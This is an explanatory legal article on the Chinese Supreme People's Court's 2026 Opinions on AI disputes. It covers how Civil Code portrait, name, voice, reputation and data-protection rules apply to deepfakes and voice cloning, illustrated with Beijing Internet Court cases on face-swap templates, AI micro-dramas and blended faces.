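# Deepfakes and voice cloning without consent under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions on AI disputes

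## What the Supreme People's Court issued and what force it has

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, published 24 articles on how judges should decide disputes involving artificial intelligence. Under Article 4, people can sue anyone who turns their name or face into a recognisable digital figure without their consent and then uses or publishes it. They can also sue over a synthetic voice that listeners can identify as theirs. Anyone who lowers a person's standing by making such a figure or voice misbehave or spread falsehoods also infringes that person's right to reputation.

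The Supreme People's Court's Opinions on Lawfully Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence (the Opinions) explain how existing personality rights apply when a computer has produced a person's likeness. Those rights are set out in Book Four of the Civil Code, China's main statute of private law, in force since 2021. They are rights in one's own person, such as name, likeness, reputation and privacy, as opposed to rights in property.

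### How face swapping and voice cloning work

"Deepfake" is the everyday word for a synthetic picture, video or recording in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did or said. The heading of Article 4 uses the Chinese phrase *AI huanlian nisheng* for this, roughly "AI face swapping and voice imitation".

The early method of face swapping uses one encoder and two decoders. The encoder is a neural network that compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers. Each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face from such a list. Because both people's pictures pass through the same encoder, the numbers come to describe things any two faces can share, such as the tilt of the head, an open mouth or the direction of the light. The operator then feeds in video of the first person and rebuilds the face in each frame with the second person's decoder. This produces the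 second person's face with the first person's expressions, and software blends its edges and colours into the original frame.

That method needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of each person. Newer systems need far fewer because most of their training happens beforehand. A face-recognition network already trained on a very large number of faces can reduce a single photograph to a numerical description of what distinguishes that face. An image generator then redraws the video to match the description, keeping the original pose and expression.

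Voice cloning works on a similar principle. A speech model first learns from thousands of speakers how written text turns into sound. It then uses a short recording of the target to capture that person's timbre, pitch and manner of speaking, and can read out any text in a similar voice, including words the person never said. The operator can get a closer likeness by training the model further on longer recordings of that person.

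A handful of photographs or a short voice recording can be enough to create a deepfake or clone a voice, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The state news agency's Chinese-language report, *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), gives the figures as a few photos and some tens of seconds of audio. Xinhua cites no test for these figures, though they fit what the newer systems require. Anyone who has posted a few pictures of themselves and one video with their voice has probably published enough.

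### How the court came to act

China has no general statute on artificial intelligence. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, People's Court Daily (人民法院报), describes how disputes over swapped faces, cloned voices and false chatbot output multiplied as the number of Chinese AI models grew from 2024. Victims had trouble gathering evidence, finding anywhere to complain and paying for a lawsuit. Court rulings varied. In one well-known case over an AI "hallucination", meaning false output presented as fact, the court cleared the company behind the system. In another, over an invented criminal charge, the court held the company liable.

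The Supreme People's Court cannot pass a statute to fill such a gap, but it can tell judges how to apply existing statutes. It gave this as its aim in the release accompanying the Opinions, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The Opinions draw on laws including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Copyright Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Civil Procedure Law.

The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor reports in *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026) that the court set up a drafting group in 2025, led by senior staff of its Research Office because the subject extended beyond intellectual property. The Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property, contributed heavily. The drafters worked through questions that judges had sent to the court's answering service and rulings in its case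 database. They also studied foreign law and consulted local courts, companies, scholars and government departments, but not the general public.

News of the draft came out in March 2026, when Li Jian, the head of the Third Civil Division, said that the court was preparing guidance and promoting a cautious, case-by-case approach, as reported in MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026). The court disclosed the drafting again on 20 April, when Li and Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the court, appeared before the press. Tao said that Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, up 25.6% on the year before, according to Cao (2026) in *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*. Commentary on the Opinions has cited this figure, but it covers data disputes and doesn't show how many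 people went to court over deepfakes.

Expectations that spring centered on intellectual property. A legal briefing, Mondaq's *AI Judicial Policies and Front-Loading of SEP Competition Become New Focal Points*, forecast rules on when AI output counts as original and on the legal nature of training a model on data. The final text includes neither, but it does cover deepfakes, and that coverage grew late in the drafting. When the court's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body on legal questions, reviewed the draft line by line, it asked for protection of dead people's names and likenesses, which the drafters added to Article 4. The committee also wanted a firmer stance on crime, which led to Article 20.

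Tao presented the finished document on 7 September 2026. Li took questions alongside Zhou Jiahai, head of the Research Office, and Si Yanli, its deputy head. Si said that deepfakes were among the matters that had drawn the strongest public reaction, according to *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026). Supreme People's Court Monitor suggests that the court timed the release for Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda, but says that no official source has confirmed this.

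### What the document covers and what it leaves out

The Opinions have five parts. The first (Articles 1 and 2) states general principles. The second (Articles 3 to 11) deals with civil wrongs and holds nearly everything that matters to the target of a fake:

- Article 3 makes fault liability the default, so that a defendant answers only for acting intentionally or carelessly unless a statute provides otherwise.
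- Article 4 covers faces, voices, reputation and the dead.
- Article 7 covers companies that offer generative AI to the public, which become liable if they fail to act promptly after proper notice.
- Article 8 covers urgent court orders.

The third part (Articles 12 to 16) covers intellectual property. The fourth (Articles 17 to 20) covers evidence, the misuse of AI in litigation, and crime. The last (Articles 21 to 24) covers the courts' working methods, including the use of published cases to keep rulings consistent.

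The court deliberately left open whether AI-generated content can be protected by copyright and how to classify the training of models on other people's works without permission. Li told the press conference that opinions had diverged widely during the drafting and that understanding of these questions still had to deepen, according to 刘 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. For now, the drafters plan to guide lower courts on both questions through reference cases and answers to judges' questions.

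Neither question determines whether a person can object to a copy of their own face. A third omission is more relevant, as the Opinions have no separate article on AI companies that ignore an obvious infringement before anyone complains. Members of the drafting group addressed this in a published commentary, and the judicial committee indicated that courts might apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which already makes online services liable for infringements by their users that the services knew or should have known about. The 24 articles therefore do not contain all the guidance that judges have received.

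### What force the Opinions have

Chinese civil judgments rest on statutes and on judicial interpretations, which are the Supreme People's Court's formal rules on how to apply a statute. Under the court's 2007 rules, an interpretation has legal effect, and a judge who relies on one must cite it in the judgment. Interpretations have document numbers beginning with *Fa Shi*, whereas the Opinions are numbered *Fa Fa* [2026] No. 10, which shows that they are not a judicial interpretation.

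The Opinions are a judicial policy document. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, written for an association of privacy professionals, that such a document creates no new law but guides courts in applying existing law, and that it carries considerable practical authority. A judge who orders the removal of a face-swapped video will therefore cite articles of the Civil Code as the legal basis for the order. The judge can still cite the Opinions in the reasoning, because the Supreme People's Court's 2018 guidance on writing judgments lets judges use its policy documents to support an argument. A claimant cannot win on Article 4 of the Opinions alone, but a trial judge who departs from it goes against the published view of the country's highest court and will presumably want a good reason.

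Supreme People's Court Monitor points to time to explain why the court did not issue an interpretation, which would have been a stronger instrument. The court means its interpretations to stay in place for years, and drafting them is often slow. Issuing opinions instead makes sense for a technology that changes from month to month, and for a court that had not made up its mind on copyright.

The Opinions took effect on 7 September 2026, the day they were published, according to People's Court Daily. *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Supreme People's Court, 2022), which covers how courts themselves use AI, also took effect on its day of issue. The date matters less to a person with a claim than it would with a new statute, because the Civil Code already applied to fakes made in 2024 or 2025, and a judge deciding such a case now can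 read the Code in light of the Opinions.

Article 4 is narrower than the common report that China has "banned" deepfakes. Xinhua's English report said people "cannot use AI to create or distribute recognizable digital replicas" of others without consent, and foreign outlets repeated the sentence, including CNA in *China's top court posts guidelines on deepfakes, AI disputes* (2026). Article 4 first restates that the use of names and likenesses must not break existing law or offend public order and good morals. It then sets out when a court will uphold a claim or find an infringement, so somebody has to bring a case. These rules don't prohibit replicas made with the subject's consent or cover invented faces in which nobody can recognise a real person, and Article 4 leaves room for exceptions in other statutes. For faces, it also refers to generating a replica *and* using or publishing it,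 whereas Xinhua wrote "create or distribute".

Chinese law already contained prohibitions before the court issued the Opinions in September 2026. Since 2021, the Civil Code has forbidden people to infringe portrait rights by using information technology to forge a likeness. Article 20 of the Opinions refers to crimes that already exist. China has also had rules on labelling AI-generated content since September 2025, which implies that not all such content is illegal.

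### Typical cases and the internet courts

Judgments are the main source on how judges treat a particular swapped face or cloned voice. China has no common-law system of precedent, and an ordinary judgment does not bind judges in later cases, but courts publish selected judgments as "typical cases". The aim is for different courts to apply the same law consistently and predictably, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

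Typical cases are also quick to produce. Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, has argued that a court can publish one soon after a new problem appears, while interpretations and policy documents take relatively long to write. Supreme People's Court Monitor counted close to two dozen sets of typical cases in November and December 2025 alone.

A typical case is a summary of a judgment that gives the facts, then the court's decision and reasons. The first one in 北京互联网法院's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a set from the Beijing Internet Court, concerns a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. In February 2023 a man surnamed Li made the picture, of a young woman at dusk, by choosing the model, writing prompts and adjusting settings, and posted it online. A man surnamed Liu cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. The court found that Li's choices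 had made the picture an original work of art, which copyright law protects. Even a well-known, officially endorsed typical case can leave the law unsettled. The court published this one in September 2025, and a year later the Supreme People's Court declined to lay down any general rule on the same question.

Some published cases carry more weight than typical cases. The Supreme People's Court designates a small number of "guiding cases", which other courts are supposed to follow in similar disputes, and it keeps a database of reference cases for judges to consult. Typical cases are good evidence of how judges reason, but a court selected them, so they are a poor guide to how often victims win.

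Several of the best-known rulings on faked faces and voices come from China's three internet courts, which specialise in disputes that arise online. The Hangzhou court opened in August 2017, and the Beijing and Guangzhou courts opened in September 2018. Parties normally file papers, exchange evidence and attend hearings online. The 2018 rules on what these courts could hear included violations of personal rights committed online, so disputes over synthetic likenesses reached them early. In April 2024, the Beijing court decided what Xinhua calls the country's first case on an AI-generated voice. All three are trial courts at the lowest level of the system. The losing side can appeal, and a ruling by one of these courts does not bind the other two.

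## The rights in a face, a name and a voice

Article 4 of the Opinions is based on rights in Book Four of the Civil Code, which China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted on 28 May 2020. China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020) gives the Chinese text of Book Four (Articles 989 to 1039) alongside the legislature's English version, where the portrait right is translated as the "right to likeness".

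Most civil codes have no separate book on personality rights and leave them largely to tort law, the rules on compensating people for wrongful harm. Wang and Xiong (2020), law professors at Renmin University, trace that arrangement in *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code* to the nineteenth century, when photographs in newspapers and advertisements first made lawyers worry about the use of people's faces. They argue that tort law is no longer enough because it mainly reacts to harm already done, while people now also license their faces by contract and need ways to stop an infringement before it spreads.

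Lawmakers were already considering face swapping when they drafted the Code. In November 2017 a Reddit user called Deepfake posted pornographic clips with the faces of female celebrities, as Liu Wentao (2023) recounts in *AI换脸技术的应用风险及法律规制*. By April 2019 the legislature's Standing Committee had added the ban on forging a likeness to the draft, according to Synced's *China Prohibits 'Deepfake' AI Face Swapping Techniques* (2019). The ban is now in Article 1019.

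Article 990 lists life, bodily integrity, health, name, trade name, portrait, reputation, honour and privacy as personality rights, but not voice. Its second paragraph adds other rights and interests that arise from personal liberty and human dignity. Wang and Xiong expect this general clause to matter most in the long run, since no legislature can foresee every new threat. They want courts applying it to weigh the interests of everyone affected.

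Many scholars interpret Article 990(2) of the Civil Code using the German doctrine of a general personality right. Liu Shuchen (2024), in *對《民法典》第990條第2款"一般人格權"的憲法解讀*, argues that it should instead give effect to Articles 37 and 38 of China's Constitution, where dignity concerns a person's outward features and standing among others. On that reading, a forged face or voice is close to the core of what the clause protects, whether or not the Code names a right that covers it.

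### Name, portrait and voice

Article 1012 gives everyone the right to choose, use and change their name and to let others use it. Article 1014 forbids interfering with that right, misappropriating a name or impersonating its holder. The claimant has to show that the defendant used the name to refer to them without permission, for instance by captioning a fake video with it or opening an account under it. Article 1017 extends the protection to pen names, stage names and screen names, but only if they are fairly well known and their use by someone else would be enough to confuse the public.

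The portrait right is the main legal basis for challenging a face swap. Article 1018 defines a portrait as the external image of a specific person, fixed in a medium such as video, sculpture or drawing, by which others can identify that person. The definition does not mention the face, so a distinctive build or posture could in principle be enough. Courts decide how recognisable the person must be.

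Article 1019 bans infringing the right by vilifying or defacing an image, or by forging one with information technology. It also bans making, using or publishing someone's image without their consent unless another law allows it. A claimant therefore has to prove that the picture shows them and that the defendant did one of these acts, but not that anyone believed the picture or thought less of them because of it. It also doesn't matter whether the defendant made money, although the General Principles of Civil Law, the 1986 statute that the Code replaced, had prohibited only the unauthorised use of a portrait for profit.

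On the wording of Article 1019 of the Civil Code, making the image is already an infringement. Article 4 of the Opinions also mentions use or publication, so a claimant would do better to rely on the Code if the fake never left the maker's computer.

The same article also bars the copyright owner of a portrait photograph from publishing, copying or exhibiting it without the sitter's consent. A company that buys a picture from a photo library has therefore not bought permission to put the face on another body.

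The Code covers voice in a single sentence, the second paragraph of Article 1023, under which courts apply the portrait provisions "by reference" (*canzhao shiyong*), meaning as far as voice and image are alike. A person can therefore object when someone records, uses or publishes their voice without consent, or forges it with software, but must show that listeners can identify them. No article states this rule outright. It comes from applying Article 1019 to voice through Article 1023, though press reports sometimes present it as the Code's own wording. China Daily's *SPC upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* (2025), for example, says that the Code explicitly forbids anyone to generate, use or disclose a voice without consent.

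### Reputation and privacy

Article 1024 forbids harming someone's reputation by insult, defamation or similar means, and defines reputation as society's assessment of their character, prestige, talent and credit. In a reputation claim, the claimant has to show that the fake lowered other people's opinion of the person. Companies also have a reputation in this sense, but only human beings have a portrait or a voice to protect.

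Under Article 1032, privacy covers the peace of a person's private life and the spaces, activities and information they do not want others to know about. Article 1033's examples of infringement include filming someone's private activities or the private parts of their body, disturbing them with calls and messages, and processing their private information. The claimant must show that something was private and that the defendant intruded on it or exposed it.

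Personal information is a broader category. Under Article 1034, it includes any recorded information that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other information, and the article lists biometric information as an example. Where personal information is also private, the privacy rules apply first, and the personal-information rules cover whatever the privacy rules do not. Wang and Xiong doubt that there is one "right" to personal information. They see the term as covering several separate claims, such as getting a copy of one's data or having an error corrected.

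### Faces and voices as biometric data

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, adds stricter rules. Article 28, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), classes biometric characteristics as sensitive personal information because leaking or misusing them can easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Anyone who handles such data must have a specific purpose, a real need and strict safeguards.

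They must also obtain separate consent (Article 29), which means the person agrees to this particular use, so ticking a box under a long list of terms is not enough. Besides the usual notice, they must explain why they need the data and how using it will affect the person (Article 30). A parent or guardian must consent for a child under 14 (Article 31). The person can withdraw consent, but this does not make earlier handling unlawful (Article 15).

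The law does not define biometric characteristics. A holiday photograph is personal information, but whether it is also biometric data is less clear. There is a stronger argument that the numerical description a face-swapping system extracts from the photograph is biometric data, because it singles out one face. The same argument applies to what a voice-cloning system extracts from a recording. Ye Ying (2024), in *AIGC背景下我国声音保护的法律路径完善*, treats the voice as important biometric information and calls for rules on its collection, use and storage.

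Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets others handle information that people have made public themselves, such as a photograph posted online, within reasonable limits and unless the person clearly refuses. Handling that would have a major influence on the person's rights and interests still requires consent. Article 6 of the Opinions applies much the same rule to the training of AI models. Judges are to consider how sensitive the information is, the setting in which the person disclosed it and what uses they could reasonably expect. For example, someone who posts a birthday video for friends to watch would hardly expect a company to build a copy of her voice from it.

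### A face-swapped pornographic video

Suppose a man takes photographs from a former classmate's social media page, puts her face on the performer in a pornographic video and posts the result in a group chat under her name. She is not famous, and nobody has ever paid to use her picture.

Her simplest claim is under the portrait right. The man used software to forge her image without her consent, and the people in the chat recognise her. He cannot defend himself by saying everyone knew the video was fake, because Article 1019 does not require anyone to be deceived. Her name in the caption supports a further claim under Article 1014.

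A reputation claim is harder to make than a portrait claim. If viewers thought the video was real, she can argue that it lowered their opinion of her. If the man had labelled it as AI-generated, her argument that he spread a falsehood would be weaker, and she would rely more on insult, which Article 1024 also covers. She still has good reason to bring a reputation claim, because it addresses what her colleagues and family now think of her and not just the use of her image.

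A privacy claim fits less well, because the body in the video belongs to someone else and the scene never happened, so the video reveals no private fact about her. The claim would fit better if the man also posted her telephone number and strangers began to call. If he sent the video to her, she could also invoke Article 1010, which covers sexual harassment by means of images.

She has a personal information claim over what happened before the video existed, because the man, and perhaps the company behind the app, processed data about her face without separate consent. Under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a handler who has harmed someone must prove that it was not at fault, whereas under ordinary fault liability the claimant must prove fault. The man might try to rely on Article 72, which exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs, but it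 is hard to see how posting pornography in a group chat could qualify.

She can plead several of these rights together. When the court decides what the man must do, Article 998 requires it to consider both parties' occupations, how far the video spread, how blameworthy he was, his purpose and methods, and the consequences.

### Rights for everyone, with a commercial side

The woman in the example has the same portrait right as a film star, because Article 1018 gives that right to every "natural person". Fame is required only for the protection of pen names and screen names under Article 1017.

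American law instead protects the commercial value of a face through the "right of publicity". *人格标识商品化权研究*, a study of commercial rights in names, portraits and voices, traces this right to *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, a 1953 case about pictures of baseball players. Courts developed it to deal with the market value of celebrity. Wang and Xiong point out that commercial value no longer belongs only to public figures, because digital businesses have turned everyone's personal information into an asset.

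Chinese courts used to have trouble with the commercial side of personality rights. In the "Lotus Girl" case of the late 1980s, the mother of a dead performer sued a novelist in Tianjin and the newspaper that had carried his novel about her daughter. The trial court ordered each defendant to pay 400 yuan and stopped further publication. As Zhang Hong (2011) shows in *死者生前人格上财产利益之保护*, the judges had considered either confiscating the author's fee as unlawful income or leaving it alone, and neither option would have given the mother a share. Zhang concludes that personality rights contain both a dignity interest and a property interest. When a person dies, Zhang would have the property interest pass to the heirs, who could exercise it for 50 years.

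*人格派生财产权初探*, a Chinese law article, rejects the idea of a right with two sides. It describes personality rights as purely negative, which means they only let their holders forbid things. On this theory, the money a person earns from their picture comes from a second right, a property right derived from personality, which people can trade and inherit. The theory fits the Code poorly, because Article 1018 puts the power to license a portrait inside the portrait right, next to the power to control the portrait's making and publication.

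### How licences work

Article 993 lets people license their name, portrait and similar attributes, but Article 992 prevents them from waiving or transferring the rights themselves. An actor can therefore allow a studio to use a digital replica in one film but cannot sell the studio the portrait right.

The contract rules favour the person portrayed. If the two sides dispute the meaning of a clause about the use of the portrait, the court must adopt the reading that favours that person (Article 1021). If they set no clear time limit, either side can end the licence at any time with reasonable notice (Article 1022). Even if they agreed a fixed term, the person portrayed can end the licence early with a proper reason and reasonable notice, but must compensate the other side for its loss unless the reason was not attributable to the person portrayed. Article 1022 gives the licensee no matching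 right.

Article 1023 extends these rules to licences of names "and the like", and it also applies the portrait provisions to voices. A voice actor who agreed to record an audiobook under a contract that does not mention AI can therefore argue that any doubt about whether it covers AI should be resolved in their favour. In the Yin case, which the Supreme People's Court published as a typical case, a media company's copyright in a voice actor's recordings did not give it the power to license the voice in them (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical*, 2025). The law firm Marks & Clerk concludes that a business needs specific and explicit permission for commercial AI use.

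Article 1022 requires a proper reason for ending a fixed-term licence early, but Article 15 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people withdraw consent to the handling of their data without giving any reason. A company could argue that it needs the data to perform the contract, since Article 13 of that law allows data to be handled without consent on that basis. It is uncertain whether this argument works for sensitive data such as a voice model, so anyone drafting a fixed-term licence would be wise to address the point expressly.

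### Is voice a right of its own?

Before the Code, some scholars wanted voice to have its own article. Yang Lixin and Hu Yan (2016), in *《中华人民共和国人格权法》建议稿及立法理由书*, published a model statute of 46 articles. Article 24 declared a right to one's voice and banned recording, distorting, imitating or splicing it without consent. They reasoned that a voice identifies a person just as a name or face does, and has both personal and commercial value. For other recognisable features of the body, their draft applied the portrait rules by cross-reference. The legislature used that approach for voice instead.

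The argument continued after the Code came into force. Yin Maokun and Li Yunbin (2024), in *人工智能时代声音侵权的私法规制*, argue that voice is an independent personality right, even though courts apply the portrait rules to protect it. Ye Ying, by contrast, argues that the present law leaves the content of a voice right undefined and that the law should create one. A voice is easy to recognise, record and reproduce, and no other personality right fully covers it. Fan would divide such a right into powers to control recording, use the voice, license it and sue over infringements.

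Liu Jingqi (2025), by contrast, argues in *声音保护"参照适用"的教义解释* that Article 1023 treats voice as an interest rather than a full right. In Liu's view, the article's reference to the portrait rules covers every aspect of voice protection except whether voice is a right. Courts should apply those rules where face and voice are alike, and weigh the factors in Article 998 where they differ in how an infringement happens or how much protection each deserves. This reading explains why the legislature used a cross-reference, since it could have created a full right by adding one word to the list in Article 990.

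The history of privacy shows why the label could matter. The 1986 statute did not mention privacy, and the Supreme People's Court at first protected it only when a disclosure damaged someone's reputation. In 2001 the court recognised it as an independent interest. According to Wang and Xiong, victims could still win compensation only if the violation was serious, it harmed the public interest and the infringer was malicious. Privacy became a named right in the Tort Liability Law of 2009.

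Voice is better protected than privacy was in 2001. Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the basic rule of fault liability, protects both civil rights and civil interests, and the portrait provisions require neither malice nor serious harm. Whether voice is labelled a right or an interest is more likely to affect borderline cases, such as those involving a human impressionist, where a judge has to decide how far to treat a voice like a portrait.

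The wording of the Opinions favours Liu Jingqi's view. Article 4 uses *xingming quan* for names and *xiaoxiang quan* for faces, where *quan* means "right". For voices it uses *shengyin quanyi*, "voice interests". The earlier judgment in the Yin case took a similar view. The National Law Review translation calls the voice right "a personal interest", while a summary published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses "voice rights and interests".

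The word choice is fairly weak evidence, however. *Quanyi* can include full rights, and Article 4 itself uses *renge quanyi*, "personality rights and interests", to cover the rights in name and portrait together. Courts can also uphold a claim over a cloned voice under Article 4 without deciding whether voice is a right.

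## When a synthetic face is unlawful

A person whose face appears on a synthetic character can win under the likeness rule in Article 4 of the Opinions by showing that someone used AI to process their name, likeness or similar features; that they did not consent; that the result is a digital replica, meaning a computer-generated figure, in which others can recognise them; and that the defendant used or published it. Many recent disputes concern AI micro-dramas, serials with very short episodes made for phones, and the two sides mostly argue about whether the character is the claimant.

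### What counts as processing

Making a face swap from someone's photographs plainly involves processing their likeness. Article 4 also mentions names, and a name may be all an image generator needs to produce a recognisable face. *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责* (Zheng Chao, Legal Daily, 2026) reports that journalists from the news site The Paper typed celebrities' names into several AI image tools, without uploading a photograph, and got highly recognisable faces. A user who does this has processed the name, even if the only pictures involved are those in the model's training data.

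Article 4 uses the term "virtual digital image" (*xuni shuzi xingxiang*) for the result but does not define it. A defendant might argue that the term means an animated figure and not a single still picture. This would help the defendant little, because Article 1018 of the Civil Code covers a likeness in any medium and the claimant can rely on the Code directly.

### Fakes that stay private

If a man generates a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer, making the picture is enough to be unlawful under Article 1019 of the Civil Code. But the likeness rule in Article 4 adds the words "and using, publishing". The Chinese punctuation between the two verbs can mean either "and" or "or".

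Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* leaves out the extra words, but they are unlikely to be a mistake. Si Yanli of the court's Research Office repeated them when explaining the rule to the press, as 刘 reported. In the neighbouring sentences of Article 4, generating synthetic speech is enough for voices, and the text on dead people refers to "making" or "using" a replica, so the drafters could have written "making" for living people's faces too.

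Even so, the private nude picture is probably unlawful. The Opinions cannot remove an act from Article 1019, and Article 4 describes claims that courts will uphold but does not require them to reject all others. The man might rely on Article 1020, which lets people use portraits for private study or the enjoyment of art, but only if the portraits are already public and the use is necessary and reasonable. Data law helps the colleague less than it would if the man had shared the picture, because it exempts personal or family affairs.

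The closest judgment is *Cheng v. Sun*, one of the Beijing Internet Court's 2025 typical cases. Cheng and Sun were in the same WeChat group for photographers. Sun used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photo into an anime-style picture of Cheng in revealing clothes, and posted it to the group. After Cheng objected several times, Sun made more pictures, including some showing Cheng with wooden legs or a third arm, and sent them to Cheng privately.

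The court held that posting to the group infringed Cheng's portrait right and reputation. It relied on the general personality right for the private messages, because the pictures were bound to humiliate Cheng and so violated human dignity. Cheng therefore won protection against pictures that no third party had seen, but the court did not say in its published reasons whether making them also infringed the portrait right. Cheng knew the pictures existed, but a person depicted in a fake that stays on someone else's hard drive will usually never find out. Courts may therefore rarely have to choose between the wording of Article 1019 and that of Article 4.

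### Who has to recognise the person

A synthetic face is recognisable if people can identify a particular real person from it. The Beijing Internet Court applied this test strictly in a case about face-swap templates, another of its 2025 typical cases.

The claimant, Liao, made short videos in historical costume and had a large following. A company turned a series of these videos into templates for a face-swapping app and charged users for access. The company replaced Liao's face in the templates with other people's, but the make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts still matched the originals. Liao sued for infringement of portrait and personal information rights.

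The court rejected the portrait claim. It reasoned that a portrait centres on the face but can extend to a distinctive part of the body or a highly recognisable movement, if that feature identifies a specific person. The features left in the templates did not, because make-up, clothes and lighting can be separated from the person who first appeared with them, and ordinary viewers would take the person in the template to be someone other than Liao. The company also had not vilified, defaced or forged Liao's image by offering the templates to users.

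The claim over personal information succeeded because the company had processed Liao's personal information without consent. It had collected videos showing Liao's face, and the software had merged some of the facial features and expressions in them with features from a new photograph. The company argued that a third party had supplied the face-swapping technology, but the court held the company responsible and ordered it to apologize in writing and pay compensation.

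Liao's case matches the reports of two judgments that the court issued on 20 June 2024. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, notes that outsourcing the swap did not help the company. The claimants were two women popular for videos in ancient Chinese style, according to China Daily's *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (2024). Although the headline says "fined", this was a civil claim, not a prosecution.

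The portrait ruling is open to question because Liao's followers might well have recognised the templates from the costumes, gestures and editing. Zheng reports that the same court, in a dispute over a face-swapped micro-drama, accepted that recognition by a particular group can be enough. However, a follower who recognises a template's source has recognised Liao's video, which is not quite the same as recognising Liao in it. The court left the use of the videos themselves to whoever held the rights in them. The distinction between recognising a video and recognising the person in it would be harder to draw for a dancer whose way of moving is as familiar as their face.

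### The micro-drama case

In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court decided the opposite kind of case, in which the face was kept and everything around it was new. Two segments of a 44-episode micro-drama showed a character who closely resembled a well-known actress, whom Zheng identifies as Dilraba Dilmurat, and viewers discussed online whether she had taken part. She sued the production company and a second company that had shown the drama on its video platform.

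*Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that the production company called the resemblance a coincidence. The company argued that it had never entered a prompt about the actress and that such a resemblance was statistically probable. It also claimed it had caused no harm, because it had removed the material quickly after she complained. The platform company relied on its licence to distribute the drama.

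The court ordered both companies to apologise publicly and compensate the actress. Judge Zhao Qi explained that a generated face can differ slightly from the original and still infringe if the public recognises the person. Online comments naming the actress were important evidence that the public recognised her. The production company, citing technical problems, could not reproduce how it had made the character, so it had nothing to support its account.

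*AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026), a comment in the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, welcomed the judgment as a sign that "technical coincidence" is no excuse. But a generated face can resemble a real person's by coincidence. For *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (2026), a Beijing Daily reporter looked through more than a hundred AI dramas and kept finding the same few faces. In one drama, viewers could tell two male characters apart only by their clothes. An expert at the Beijing Science Center explained that training data lean towards regular, attractive faces and that producers also choose conventionally good-looking results, so the output drifts towards an average. Since many film stars are conventionally good-looking too, some generated faces will resemble a star without anyone intending it.

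Copying a real face also helps producers keep a character's appearance consistent. The head of one AI drama studio told the newspaper that generated characters tend to change between scenes. A heroine with round eyes in one scene may have narrow ones in the next. To prevent this, producers give the model a fixed reference face. The quickest source is a set of photographs of a real actor, influencer or private individual, taken from several angles.

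A producer that invented or licensed a face should therefore be able to show the reference pictures, prompts and early drafts. With these records, it could argue that it never processed the claimant's likeness, as Article 4 requires, and that it was not at fault, which matters for compensation. The second argument would be weaker if viewers named a real actress in the comments and the producer left the episodes online. The Beijing court did not have to decide how far good records would help, because the production company could not show how it had made the face.

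### Lookalikes and blended faces

A human lookalike raises a different difficulty, because someone who happens to resemble a star also has a portrait right and can license their own face. It would be odd if the star could prevent this merely because some viewers were confused. The producer's position is much weaker if it uses the star's name in the title or advertising, since that invites viewers to associate the lookalike with the star.

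People who complain about a resemblance also risk being sued. In August 2026, the Chongqing news site Hualong reported in *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* that an actress had complained about an AI lead who closely matched her photographs. The producers denied copying her and took her to court.

"Face blending" (*ronglian*) makes the comparison harder still. A producer mixes several people's features, or alters a copied face until it no longer matches anyone exactly. The commercial model Qihai has encountered both outright copying and something closer to blending. In March 2026, Qihai accused the makers of the AI drama *Peach Blossom Hairpin* of giving Qihai's face to a villain who beats women and abuses animals. In June, after Qihai had begun legal action, advertisements for AI dramas on several platforms showed faces with proportions similar to Qihai's and even the same moles, though some details differed.

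Qihai suspects that the original producers trained a model on a whole set of Qihai's photographs and that the leading Chinese image models have now been trained on them too. The first suspicion is plausible, but the second is less so. Using pictures as a reference or to train one studio's model does not normally change other companies' models, although a platform could collect users' uploads for later training.

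The court's test is whether viewers identify a particular person in the face. The moles help Qihai's case because few people have the same pattern in the same places. Beijing Daily summed up expert opinion on blended faces in a subheading that said, in effect, that being "similar" is enough for liability. That is a looser standard, since many people look similar. If viewers can recognise two people in one blended face, both should have a claim.

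If no one is recognisable in the synthetic face, the portrait claim fails. But Liao's case suggests that feeding a person's photographs into the software can still infringe their personal information rights, even when the result no longer shows them. The claimant would have to prove which photographs were used, which is hard for someone outside the studio.

*Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026) reports that other bloggers accused *Peach Blossom Hairpin* of copying their facial features, outfits and make-up. Under the reasoning in Liao's case, copying the outfits and make-up would not by itself support a portrait claim. One of the bloggers, known as Baicai, sued and settled before trial. Qihai's case was still pending in November 2026.

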